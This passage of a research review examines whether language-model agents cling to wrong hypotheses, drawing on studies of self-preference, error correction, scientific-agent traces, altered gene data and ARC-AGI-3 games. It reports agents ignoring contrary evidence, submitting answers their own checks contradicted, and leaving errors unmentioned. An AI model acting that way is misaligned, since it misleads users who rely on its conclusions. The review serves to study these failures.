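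Kumaran and colleagues then told the model that the first answer came from another language model of similar size. The effect of seeing the first answer disappeared. The model changed the answer in 33.2% of trials when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. They conclude that the model sticks to an answer only if the answer is its own.

This is the most direct evidence that authorship matters, but the new prompt also included a warning that the other model's accuracy was unknown. The original prompt had no such warning about the model's own answer. A model with no bias toward its own answers could still reasonably give less weight to an answer of unknown accuracy. A fairer comparison would state the same accuracy for both.

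### Do models favour what they have chosen?

People tend to remember and judge an option more favorably once they have chosen it, a tendency psychologists call choice-supportive bias. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tests for it in two ways.

In a memory task, 17 models chose between pairs of options with ten features each, such as "very comfortable seats". They then had to say which option each feature belonged to. Most models were more accurate about good features of the option they had chosen than of the one they had rejected. The difference was highly significant (F = 3,455), but this statistic doesn't measure its size. Larger models tended to be less biased than smaller ones from the same family, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant bias. GPT models were also more likely to assign bad features to the chosen option, which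 suggests a general tendency to assign features to that option rather than a bias in its favour.

In an evaluation task, 19 models interpreted neutral traits of a chosen and a rejected job candidate. GPT-4o rated each interpretation from −5 (negative) to 5 (positive). Most models described the chosen candidate's traits more favourably. Zhuang and colleagues then changed "was chosen" in the prompt to "was chosen by you":

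| Who made the choice | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, told only that the candidate "was chosen" | 2.30 | −1.6 | 3.9 |
| Model, told "was chosen by you" | 3.50 | −2.3 | 5.8 |
| People judging their own choices | 2.11 | −2.17 | 4.3 |

About two thirds of the gap appeared even without the words "by you". The remaining third is less certain, because Zhuang and colleagues report a significance test for the gap under each wording but not for the increase when "by you" was added. Separate agents also made the choice and the evaluation, so "by you" changed only what the evaluating agent was told.

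Models can respond to an authorship label even when it is false. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o normally linked positive words to itself. When given a false identity, it linked every positive word to Gemini and every negative word to GPT in three of four tests. Associating words is very different from defending a hypothesis, but the results show that what a model is told about authorship can affect it more than who the author really is.

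### Moving an error out of the model's own thoughts

Kang and colleagues found that when reasoning models reflect on an answer, they mostly repeat it. Part of the reason may be where the answer appears. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into an agent's thoughts. They kept the tasks in which the agent carried on without pointing out the error, then asked it to check its reasoning and name any mistake. Some versions of the prompt also included an exact copy of the wrong step, presented as a user's message, a calculator's output or an entry in a block labelled "memory".

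The table shows how often models named the error in arithmetic problems, with 30 problems for each model.

| Model | Error only in its thoughts | Copy in a user's message | Copy in a memory block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 16.7% | 43.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 60.0% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% |

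At least one of the new labels produced a significant improvement in ten of the 12 combinations of model and task. The gain for gpt-oss-20b was not significant. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, named the error every time, regardless of where the error appeared, but the researchers ran only 57 trials with this model.

Repeating the error didn't explain the gain. When Chen and colleagues put the second copy inside Qwen's thoughts, the model named the error in only 23.3% of cases. General warnings that its earlier thoughts might contain mistakes didn't help either. But the results don't isolate the effect of authorship. Plain square brackets around the copy raised Qwen's rate to 33.3%, and the rate was only 30% with a system message that used a meaningless tag. The word "memory" therefore accounted for much of the gain, and that word doesn't identify who wrote the text.

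A model can also fail to name an error without being misled by it. Qwen gave the right final answer 76.7% of the time when the error was only in its thoughts and 80% when the memory block repeated it. Llama's accuracy fell from 70% to 56.7%, but neither change was significant. The models had often recalculated the step without mentioning the mistake. An agent can't recalculate the cause of a fault as easily, and an error it works around without mentioning may stay in its notes and mislead it later.

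Chen and colleagues also report that Qwen adopted wrong claims from its own thoughts 83% of the time, but from outside sources at most 3.3% of the time. This contrast may be overstated, because in the main experiment 83% was exactly the share of cases in which Qwen failed to name the error, and it usually still got the answer right.

An agent's stored hypotheses normally return to the model as a file or a memory block, separate from its current reasoning. If these results carry over, an agent may criticise its notes more readily than its current reasoning. That could depend on how the scaffold presents the notes. When Chen and colleagues told Qwen to treat the memory as true and not to verify it, the share of wrong claims it adopted rose from 3.3% to 70%.

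### People can be less confident in their own hypotheses

Research on people also gives reason to doubt that whoever comes up with an idea is always the most attached to it. In 1994 the psychologist Derek Koehler asked people to come up with a hypothesis, such as which film would win the Oscar for Best Picture, and had others judge the same hypotheses. The people who came up with the hypotheses were less confident in them than the people who only judged them. Koehler proposed that they had thought of several possibilities before settling on one and still had the others in mind. The effect reversed when everyone worked from a fixed list of options. When the people who came up with the hypotheses did an unrelated task before stating their confidence, their confidence rose and the effect disappeared.

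Koehler and Harvey (1997), in *Confidence Judgments by Actors and Observers*, compared three tasks:

| Task | Authors' confidence | Observers' confidence | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a country from its outline and a few facts | 38% | 50% | 32% |
| Date a historical event | 43% | 47% | 23% |
| Choose a drug dose for a simulated patient | 60% | 53% | 27% |

The difference for dates was not significant. In the drug task, which most resembles an agent's loop, people chose a dose, saw the result and chose again. Those who chose the doses were the more confident group. Koehler and Harvey suggest that some control over the outcome, or regular feedback, might explain the reversal, but the tasks differed in many other ways.

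An agent that rereads its note in a new context is partly in the position of an observer given someone else's hypothesis, because it may no longer have the alternatives it considered when it wrote the note. Its confidence could then rise without new evidence, as it did in 1994 for participants who had generated their own hypotheses and then done an unrelated task. Koehler and Harvey failed to reproduce that rise when more questions of the same kind filled the delay, so the parallel is tentative.

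Working with a hypothesis may be enough to strengthen belief in it. Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed studies in which people became more confident in a possibility after explaining or imagining it. He argued that any task that makes people temporarily treat a hypothesis as true can have this effect. An agent does something similar whenever it plans its next step on the assumption that the cache is stale, whether it or someone else wrote the note.

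A second reader doesn't necessarily help. Koehler and Harvey asked some observers to suggest an alternative before judging the original guess, but this didn't make them less confident. In the dating task, their alternatives were only about half as far from the original guess as independent guesses would have been. A model that criticises an agent's notes could adopt their premise in the same way. Ownership may still affect how well people test an idea, even when it doesn't raise their confidence. In *Effects of Hypothesis Generation on Hypothesis Testing in Rule-Discovery Tasks*, students tested hypotheses supplied by the experimenter better than ones they came up with themselves.

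### Authorship or presence?

The most realistic comparison involves recent models taking over unfinished work. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that stopped agents after they had entered a wrong value in a planning grid, then had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. When a user's note pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value, the models got 66% of upcoming entries right, compared with 51% when the note was uninformative. When the researchers instead rewrote the history so that the agent seemed to have entered the correct value itself, the models got 44% right, compared with 50% with the original history.

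So the same value helped when it appeared in a user's note but did harm when it appeared as the agent's own action. But the rewritten history also falsely implied that the entry needed no more work, which would be a good reason not to return to it. The histories came from other models too, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model is attached to its own work.

In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) tested models on drafts they had actually written. Four models accepted verified corrections to their own drafts about as readily as a model that hadn't written them. The difference was 5 percentage points, within the margin of error, though the study couldn't rule out an effect of up to about 13 points. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) found that agents trusted outdated notes too much across a range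 of model sizes, and a control showed that the effect wasn't specific to memory.

These results don't measure each cause's share of lock-in, but they suggest that the hypothesis's presence contributes more than its authorship. Most of the favouritism in Zhuang and colleagues' task remained without the words "by you", and models that really were the authors accepted corrections readily. Kumaran and colleagues' result points the other way, but their prompt changed the source's stated reliability as well as its name. Labels clearly affect whether a model points out an error, but we still don't know whether they affect how long an agent keeps a wrong hypothesis.

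To find out, researchers could stop an agent that has kept notes for many steps and now holds a wrong hypothesis. They would restart it from that point several times, with the same raw results and tools but different notes:

- its own hypothesis, labelled as its own
- the same words, credited to another agent with the same stated reliability
- equally wrong notes from another model, labelled as its own
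- no hypothesis at all

Changing only the label that says who wrote the hypothesis would measure the effect of apparent authorship, and changing only the real author would measure any attachment that the label doesn't explain. The version with no hypothesis would show how much harm comes from having one in the context. Researchers would need to record which tests the agent runs next and how many contrary results it sees before abandoning the hypothesis, because asking it once whether the note is correct would measure neither.

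## Do agents doing scientific work revise their hypotheses?

In scientific tasks, researchers can follow a hypothesis from the agent's first guess to its final answer. N. M. Anoop Krishnan, Kevin Jablonka and their colleagues did this in a study published in April 2026, with more than 25,000 runs in eight domains, mostly in chemistry and materials science. According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, the agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of the runs whose reasoning the team analysed, and used contrary evidence to change their output in only 26%. This looks like widespread lock-in, but the figures depend heavily on what the team counted.

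### Turning a run into a graph

In some of the eight domains, agents mainly had to carry out a known procedure, such as training a program to predict the energy of a material. In others they had to work out something hidden, such as which ions were in a solution or which molecule had produced a set of measurements. The team ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B in two scaffolds, ReAct and one that let the model call tools without writing out its thoughts.

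The team then studied the full records, or traces, of 619 ReAct runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled them in two passes. In the first, it marked each step as a hypothesis, a test, evidence (whatever a tool returned), a judgment about the evidence, or a commitment to an answer without enough support. In the second, it linked the steps, for example connecting a judgment to a hypothesis it contradicts, or an old hypothesis to the new one that replaces it. A program can search the resulting graph for patterns. Evidence with no link to any later step counts as ignored.

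In one of these runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule from a spectrum that shows, among other things, how many hydrogen atoms sit in matching positions. It suspected an isopropyl ester (a hypothesis) and simulated that molecule's spectrum (a test). The simulation had six hydrogens at a point where the real spectrum had three (evidence). The agent wrote that the molecule was not the ester (a judgment that contradicts the hypothesis), but submitted the ester anyway, arguing that simulations can be wrong and the other signals fitted. A simulation can put a signal in slightly the wrong place, but the six hydrogens follow from the ester's structure, so simulation error was a poor explanation for the mismatch. In the graph, the hypothesis has a contradiction pointing at it and no link to a replacement.

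Agents revised no hypothesis in 71% of all the labelled traces, left a hypothesis untested in 53%, and ran several independent tests of the same hypothesis in only 7%. The table gives the percentage of each model's traces that showed each pattern.

| Pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some evidence ignored | 81 | 77 | 35 |
| No hypothesis revised | 57 | 78 | 82 |
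| Hypothesis revised after contrary evidence | 41 | 21 | 13 |
| Contradiction left unresolved | 23 | 24 | 8 |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 13 | 2 | 6 |

### What the percentages mean

A trace counts towards the 68% if the agent ignored even one result. An agent that uses each result with probability 0.95 has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of leaving at least one of 20 results unused. Claude, the best-performing model, tended to call more tools than the others, so it had more results to leave unused. This may be why it has the worst figure in the first row.

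Agents may also ignore evidence for reasons other than bias. In another spectrum task, Claude asked for a list of molecules with the right chemical formula and received 20, including the correct one. It then guessed structures one by one without going back to the list. Nothing on the list counted against a hypothesis Claude favoured, so this looks more like carelessness than bias.

The 26% is the share of all traces that contain such a revision, including traces where no result contradicted the agent, so it is not the share of refuted hypotheses that agents gave up. An agent whose first guess was right had nothing to revise, and its trace would also add to the 71%. Comparing the third and fourth rows of the table gives a better indication of lock-in. Claude revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence in 41% of its traces and left a contradiction unresolved in 23%, although one trace can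 contain both. Krishnan told Science News that even with clear contrary evidence, the AI "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan". That did happen, but Claude did it less often than it changed its hypothesis. The count may leave out contradictions that the agent never noticed, which would make the comparison understate lock-in.

The labelling probably overstates how much evidence the agents ignored. The labelling model read 20 messages at a time, so it could miss a link between a result and a much later step. It was also instructed to draw a link only if the text explicitly supported it, so an agent that silently dropped a hypothesis would appear not to have revised it. Human experts agreed with about 96% of the labels and links in a sample of 25 traces, but they seem to have judged only those the model had produced, which wouldn't reveal the ones it had missed. The appendix also gives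 conflicting revision rates for Claude and GPT-4o. Its table has the 41% and 21% shown above, but its text gives 4% and 1%. The overall figure of 26% fits the table.

The three models date from 2024 and 2025. In one small check on a newer model, *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) sorted the steps of a GPT-5.5 planning agent in a similar way and found no explicit belief updates in three runs. Nobody had asked that agent to write down its beliefs, so it too may have updated them without saying so.

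### The model mattered more than the scaffold

Agents had close to perfect scores on tasks with a known procedure. On tasks that required testing hypotheses, their chance of solving the same task in all of four attempts was below 10%. Yet their reasoning patterns were similar in both kinds of task. An agent following a known procedure can ignore a result or skip a test and still finish, but an agent that has to identify an unknown molecule often can't.

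A statistical analysis attributed 41.4% of the explained differences in success to the choice of model and 1.5% to the choice of scaffold. Krishnan and Jablonka's team conclude that better scaffolds alone won't fix the problem and that developers need to train models to reason well. But the two scaffolds were simple and very similar. Neither kept a separate list of hypotheses, so the study didn't test whether hypothesis memory helps or hurts. When the context filled up, the scaffolds cut older tool results to 100 characters but kept everything the agent had written. This is relevant to lock-in because, in a long run, the agent's interpretation could stay in context after the evidence for it had been cut.

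Models may reason this way because scientists rarely publish their failures. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose this explanation in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a position paper that Krishnan and Jablonka co-wrote. They argue that a model trained on published papers sees conclusions without the abandoned ideas that came before them, and so never learns when to give up a hypothesis. They don't test this explanation. If they are right, the gap may be easier to close than it seems, because a model trained by trial and error also learns from its own failures. Lidayan and colleagues used rewards in this kind of training to improve a small model's written beliefs.

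### Taking over a half-finished run

Krishnan and Jablonka's team inserted part of an old run into a new one to see how earlier reasoning affects an agent. They chose tasks that agents solved between 20% and 80% of the time. The new agent received either the first one or two steps of an earlier run, or all but the last one or two. The scaffold repeated the old actions so that the agent had real results, and nothing indicated to the agent that it hadn't taken these steps itself.

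Giving agents one or two steps from a successful run raised their success rate on tasks with a known procedure. On tasks that required hypothesis testing, agents improved little unless they were given nearly the whole solution.

Inheriting a failed run hurt agents most when the run was nearly complete. In the two domains where agents had to identify molecules or ions, those that inherited such a run succeeded at most 12% of the time, compared with at least 20% for those that started from scratch. When the task was to train a prediction program, agents that inherited a failed run still succeeded at least 40% of the time. Agents therefore seem to find it much harder to abandon a bad line of reasoning when they have to interpret the evidence themselves.

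This is some of the most direct evidence that an agent can get stuck on reasoning it has inherited, but it doesn't isolate attachment to a hypothesis. A failed run may have collected the wrong measurements, and the agent that takes over would have to notice this and collect new ones. In the ion task, repeating the old actions could also use up part of a limited sample. And the new agent inherited the entire history, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the wrong hypothesis from the effect of the rest of that history.

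### What agents do when the data change

Another way to test whether agents respond to evidence is to change the evidence and compare their answers. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, did this with 18 multiple-choice questions about cells, eleven on gene activity and seven on how common different cell types are. Each question came from a published study and included that study's data. Zhang and Li made one version of the data with the key evidence removed and another in which the evidence pointed to a different answer. They checked every edit with a statistic chosen in advance.

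One question asks which gene the researchers used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in a human tendon. The answer is PECAM1, a well-known marker of these cells. Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 from the data, and all 16 runs still chose it. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that the gene was missing but chose it as "the only option left". In the reversed version, Zhang and Li swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7, a muscle gene, so that PAX7 looked like the marker. Five runs switched to PAX7 and 11 stayed with PECAM1.

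Over all 18 questions, three Claude models gave the right answer 95% of the time with the original data and 83% of the time with no data. After Zhang and Li removed the evidence, the agents said that the data couldn't settle the question in only 35% of runs, and in 84% of those they still gave the original answer. Much of this happened because the format forced the agents to choose an answer. When Zhang and Li added an "insufficient data" option, agents chose it in 57% of the runs with the evidence removed and never when the data were intact.

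Giving the original answer is harder to excuse when the evidence is reversed, because the data did support an answer. The Claude models followed the reversed evidence in 61% of runs and gave the original answer in 30%. Agents chose the extra option only 6% of the time, so it made little difference here.

Keeping the original answer can still be rational. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 found that the gene RHO was far more active in the eye's cone cells than in its rod cells. Biologists have long known that the reverse is true, and the model decided that someone had mislabelled the column. Suppose the odds that the textbooks are right about RHO are a million to one, and that one data file in a thousand has such a labelling error. The reversed data are then a thousand times more likely if the textbooks are wrong, but the odds are still a thousand to one that the textbooks are right, so a Bayesian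 would also conclude that the file was mislabelled. The questions also asked about the findings of real studies, so the original answers were still correct about the real world.

Agents followed even biologically ordinary reversals, such as a change in the proportions of different cells, only slightly more often (67%). A careful scientist would have reported a conflict, but most of the runs that gave the original answer never mentioned one. The agents were more honest when they rated their own answers. Only 13% of the runs that stayed with the original answer claimed that the data fully supported it, compared with 84% of the runs that followed the reversal.

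### Loyalty to a hypothesis or background knowledge?

Every run started without notes or memory from the run on the original data, so the agents could not have been sticking to an answer from that run. Something in the question, the study's background or the model's training drew them to PECAM1.

Zhang and Li tested the role of background knowledge by replacing gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions. The data contained the same evidence, but the models could no longer recognise the genes. The table gives the percentages for real names first, then for codes.

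| Model | Correct with original data | Correct with no data | Followed reversed evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97 → 100 | 90 → 40 | 60 → 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 → 90 | 97 → 37 | 43 → 97 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 → 83 | 73 → 3 | 70 → 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 → 93 | 87 → 30 | 53 → 93 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 90 → 83 | 87 → 27 | 53 → 87 |

With the names hidden, the models could still analyse the data, and they nearly always followed it. Claude Sonnet 5 improved the most, from 43% to 97%. This is strong evidence that background knowledge caused most of the resistance. Claude runs followed the reversed evidence about as often on questions the models could answer without data (62%) as on the others (57%), which fits this explanation less well. But the models could answer most questions without data, so the second group is small, and hiding the names is the better test.

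The distinction matters for fixing the problem, because clearing an agent's notes can remove a bad hypothesis it wrote down but not what the model learned in training. Zhang and Li's agents already began every run without notes from earlier runs. An agent may also form a hypothesis from background knowledge early in a run and then defend it, in which case both its training and its loyalty to its own hypothesis would contribute. To isolate loyalty, researchers could hide the gene names, let an agent settle on an answer from the original data, and then give it the reversed data in the same run.

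Background knowledge doesn't always override the data. In *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, Chauhan (2026) gave a Claude agent measurements from simulated worlds with slightly altered laws of physics. In one, gravity weakened with distance raised to the power 2.3 instead of 2. The agent found the altered law in four of five runs, and in one of them it cited the slow rotation of the orbit as a reason to reject the familiar law. In a world with altered drag, it succeeded in only one of five runs. In one of the failures, the agent calculated an exponent of about 1.54, close to the true 1.6, but chose ordinary linear drag because it was simpler. The simpler law still predicted new data well, so the agent had only weak evidence against it. Chauhan had completed about a third of the planned runs, including only two with the normal laws, and draws no conclusion about what caused the failures.

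### Longer research projects

Recent agents show similar weaknesses on real research problems. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), agents had no set time limit and up to five retries, but they sometimes accepted a result "despite contradictory evidence" or treated a few limited checks as proof that they had finished. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, coding agents tried to rediscover a known way of telling particles apart. In 8 of 28 attempts, they reached a result that looked right through reasoning that failed when conditions changed.

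Better notes may not be enough to prevent this. In *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026), researchers told agents to record each finding, its evidence, and what results would disprove it, then reread these records before proposing an explanation. This helped little, partly because the agents had overlooked important evidence and so never recorded it. Giving them ready-made summaries of the patterns in the data seems to have helped more.

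Agents sometimes correct themselves without being told to. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes a twelve-week experiment in which agents wrote studies, reviewed one another's work and discussed it in chat rooms. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, 32 times in total and often within hours of announcing them. Most of the agents' experiments involved training or examining small language models, so an agent could check a claim by running code. The count leaves out false claims that no agent corrected, so it doesn't measure how often agents revise when they should.

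## Do the newest models still lock onto wrong hypotheses?

Much of the evidence so far comes from models that newer ones have surpassed. The clearest comparison with newer models comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. The best models scored below 1% in March 2026, and several scored above 97% by November. A player's first guess about an unfamiliar game is often wrong, so an agent that couldn't give up a wrong guess should do badly.

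### How the games work

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of 135 games, 25 of them public. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what these actions do or how to win, so the player has to find out by trying things. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so background knowledge should matter less than it did in Zhang and Li's questions about genes.

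Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine rules from earlier levels. The designers deliberately made the first level easy, and even random actions sometimes win it, so winning it is weak evidence that the player understands the rules.

The score for a level compares the agent's number of actions with that of a typical person playing for the first time:

level score = (person's actions / agent's actions)²

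As ARC Prize explains, an agent that needs twice as many actions as the person scores 25% on a level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. An unfinished level scores nothing. The game's score is an average of the level scores weighted by level number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1 and level 3 counts three times as much. In a seven-level game, an agent that finished only the first level at a typical person's speed would score 1/28, or 3.6%. An agent with a wrong theory can lose some points through wasted actions, but it loses far more if it never gets past the early levels.

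### Winning with a wrong theory

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 runs by the two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18% on private games. The analysts wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning, and then checked the findings by hand.

One of the games, ka59, has two characters and two target outlines. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 wrongly concluded that clicking teleported the active character. The first level could be won despite this mistake, and Opus won it in 37 actions. The second level required pushing things and matching shapes, but Opus revised its theory to "click each target to fill it" and never recovered from the mistake. It scored 2.04% for the game, which is about the score for winning only the first level in 37 actions if a typical person needed 28.

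The win was very weak evidence for Opus's theory, because the same actions also won under the real rules. The shop's agent had similarly weak evidence when it cleared the cache and saw the right price. Opus had not misread the first result, and it was reasonable to try the theory again on the second level. But when the clicks stopped working, Opus stayed locked onto the idea that clicking would solve the level and adjusted other parts of its theory.

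Other failures had little to do with lock-in. ARC Prize found that the models' most common failure was noticing what an action did but not working out how it helped them win. In cd82, Opus knew by step 6 that one action rotated a bucket and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it should turn the bucket before pouring. In ar25, where things move as mirror images of each other, Opus understood the mirroring by step 4 and won the first level. On the second, it discovered at step 227 that it could move the mirror's axis, but instead of building on its correct hypothesis, it drifted into invented rules about punching holes. ARC Prize doesn't count how many runs showed each kind of failure, so we can't tell from its analysis how common lock-in was.

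OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had almost the opposite problem. In ka59, it recognised the two targets and its ability to switch to the second character, but it never committed to a plan based on this. In ar25, it mentioned the mirror effect and then kept comparing the game to others, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong. An agent often has to act on a hypothesis for several moves to test it, so if it keeps going back to other ideas, it may never test a hypothesis that is correct.

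The contrast between the two models may come partly from how ARC Prize ran them. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the standard test, so ARC Prize studied it in a separate mode designed to make it describe its interpretation of the game more explicitly. That mode may have led it to mention more possibilities.

The standard scaffold could also make a model seem indecisive. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could read its recent moves and the brief notes it had written with them, but not the reasoning behind them. OpenAI was studying a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but if GPT-5.5 faced the same conditions, it had to interpret the game again at every move and could have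 dropped a good plan because it no longer had the reasoning that led to it.

### Checking a theory against every past move

An agent can also write its theory as a computer program, which makes some mistakes easier to find. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026), an agent writes a program to predict what the game will do. The scaffold supplies a second program that replays the agent's past actions and checks whether the predictions match what appeared on the grid. The agent can then test a plan in its own program before using any real actions. The tool that runs the plan in the real game compares each new grid with the prediction and stops the plan at the first mismatch.

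This makes it harder for the agent to explain away a contrary result, because the predicted grid either matches or it doesn't. HypoExplore instead has a model make that judgment. Even a perfect match only shows that the theory fits what has happened so far, so a theory can pass on the first level and still be wrong about a rule that only matters on the second.

With GPT-5.5, Rodionov's agent solved 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.1% on average. It won every level of ka59 and ar25 and got full marks for both. So the same model could find and use the right rules in games where ARC Prize had seen it hesitate. But the two setups differed in several ways, since Rodionov's agent could write and run code as well as check its predictions. The 58.1% average is also not directly comparable with GPT-5.5's official 0.43%, because the public games are easier than the private ones.

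The agent still failed badly at some games. It spent 1,586 actions on the first level of dc22 without winning, although the older GPT-5.4 had won four of the six levels. Rodionov suggests that the agent may have committed too early to a wrong or overly specific theory and then kept refining it, but he doesn't test this. Each model played each game only once, and scores varied a lot between runs, so bad luck could also explain some of the failures.

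### Which parts did the agent need?

Two months later, in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), Rodionov compared four versions of a simpler agent. The first only had to keep a written description of the game. The second also had to maintain a program that modelled it. The third received regular prompts to simplify the program, and the fourth also received templates for writing the program and tools for checking it against past results. All four could run code whenever they wanted. The table gives their average percentage scores on the public games.

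| Model and reasoning effort | Written description | With a program | With simplification | With checking as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Requiring the agent to maintain a program didn't reliably help, and with GPT-5.5 it lowered the score at both effort levels. The version with checking scored highest in every row, but sometimes by less than two points, and by Rodionov's measure it used about two to three times as much compute as the written description alone. A better model or more reasoning usually made a bigger difference.

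Checking didn't prevent every severe failure either. With GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, the version with checking scored 4.8% on the game r11l, while the version with only a written description scored 90.6%. In another run, the agent with checking used 1,008 actions on a level that takes a typical person 61. Rodionov later discarded that run because a computer restart had interrupted other games in the set. He calls this kind of failure "tunnel vision", but he infers it mainly from scores and action counts, which would look much the same if the agent had tried many theories and none had worked.

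Rodionov then prompted agents that kept losing the same level to look for evidence they had missed, form a new hypothesis and plan the next attempt differently. The score for GPT-5.5 with checking rose from 74.8% to 82.0%. He had also made the game software faster, so the prompt may not account for the whole increase.

The newer GPT-5.6 Sol did much better even without the extra tools. At maximum effort, the agent with only a written description won all 183 public levels, using 41% fewer actions than typical people. The version with checking also won every level and scored slightly higher, 98.8% against 96.0%. Both agents kept their conversation within each game, so they had more information than the description alone.

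This is strong evidence that an agent can store its own theories and still correct them. The main reservation is that the games were public before OpenAI released the model, so the model may have seen material about them in training. Rodionov hid the names of the games and the benchmark, but the model could still have recognised a game from its grid.

### What GPT-6 Astra gained by keeping its reasoning

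Results on private games largely remove that concern. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from September 2026 for two memory setups. In the standard setup, the agent carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. In the other, the scaffold also preserved the model's private reasoning between actions and summarised the conversation when it became too long. The table gives the scores in percent.

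| Reasoning effort | Chosen notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

When the scaffold preserved its reasoning, Astra scored nearly 100% at every reasoning effort setting. At maximum effort, it used fewer actions than a typical person on 96% of levels. When the scaffold kept only its notes, Astra scored far lower, and its score depended much more on the effort setting. It did worse at low effort than with reasoning switched off, perhaps because a model without private reasoning must reason in its visible reply, where it can keep the results as notes.

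ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise. The model invented a compact notation for the positions of objects, the effects of controls and the order of planned moves. One note lists the cells to click to rotate a mechanism and to lengthen or shorten parts of it. Each entry is a hypothesis about what a control does, but Astra wrote it as a fact. None of the published examples includes a confidence level or an alternative explanation. This may do little harm in a game with fixed rules, because the agent can test a control by clicking it again.

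The gap between the two columns shows that relying on chosen notes lowered Astra's score, but it doesn't show that the notes made Astra biased. An agent may leave out a result because it doesn't yet know the result will matter, forget the purpose of a half-finished plan, or use up actions relearning something. Any of these would lower an agent's score even if it had no preference for its current hypothesis.

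ARC Prize doesn't report whether Astra kept wrong hypotheses despite contrary results it could still read, or whether its notes left out contrary results more often than favourable ones. Showing confirmation bias would require evidence of one or the other. The score doesn't measure how often Astra got stuck, because an agent that won every level but always needed 26% more actions than a typical person would also score about 63%. ARC Prize observes that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. Unsolved levels therefore probably account for much of the lost score, but they could have many causes.

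Astra solved almost everything with a scaffold that preserved its reasoning, which counts against the idea that agents usually cling to their first guess when they reread their own reasoning. But the preserved reasoning would also have contained details of past results and rejected ideas, and the benefit of that information could have outweighed some entrenchment.

OpenAI had seen a similar effect in July. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them. The model also wrote only a sixth as much, which suggests that it had spent much of its effort working out the game again. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its model is better than the official score implied, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra are consistent with its result.

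### Later models

Anthropic's models improved almost as much on ARC-AGI-3 over the year. Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, and Opus 4.8 reached 1.5% in June. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) notes that Opus 4.8 did well on early levels but "still committed to a wrong sub-goal". Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.7%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and GPT-6.2 100%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. The list doesn't separate scores achieved with preserved reasoning from those achieved with notes alone. Its GPT-6 score matches the one achieved with preserved reasoning, so the other top scores may not show what those models can do with only notes.

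Some other recent models still score very low. Claude Haiku 5.5 got 2.8% in October, and a DeepSeek V4.1 Flash model released that month got 5.8%. Many agents run on smaller models like these because they cost less. We don't know whether they fail the way Opus 4.7 did in ka59, because a low score can also mean a model never had a good hypothesis.

### When the evidence is less clear

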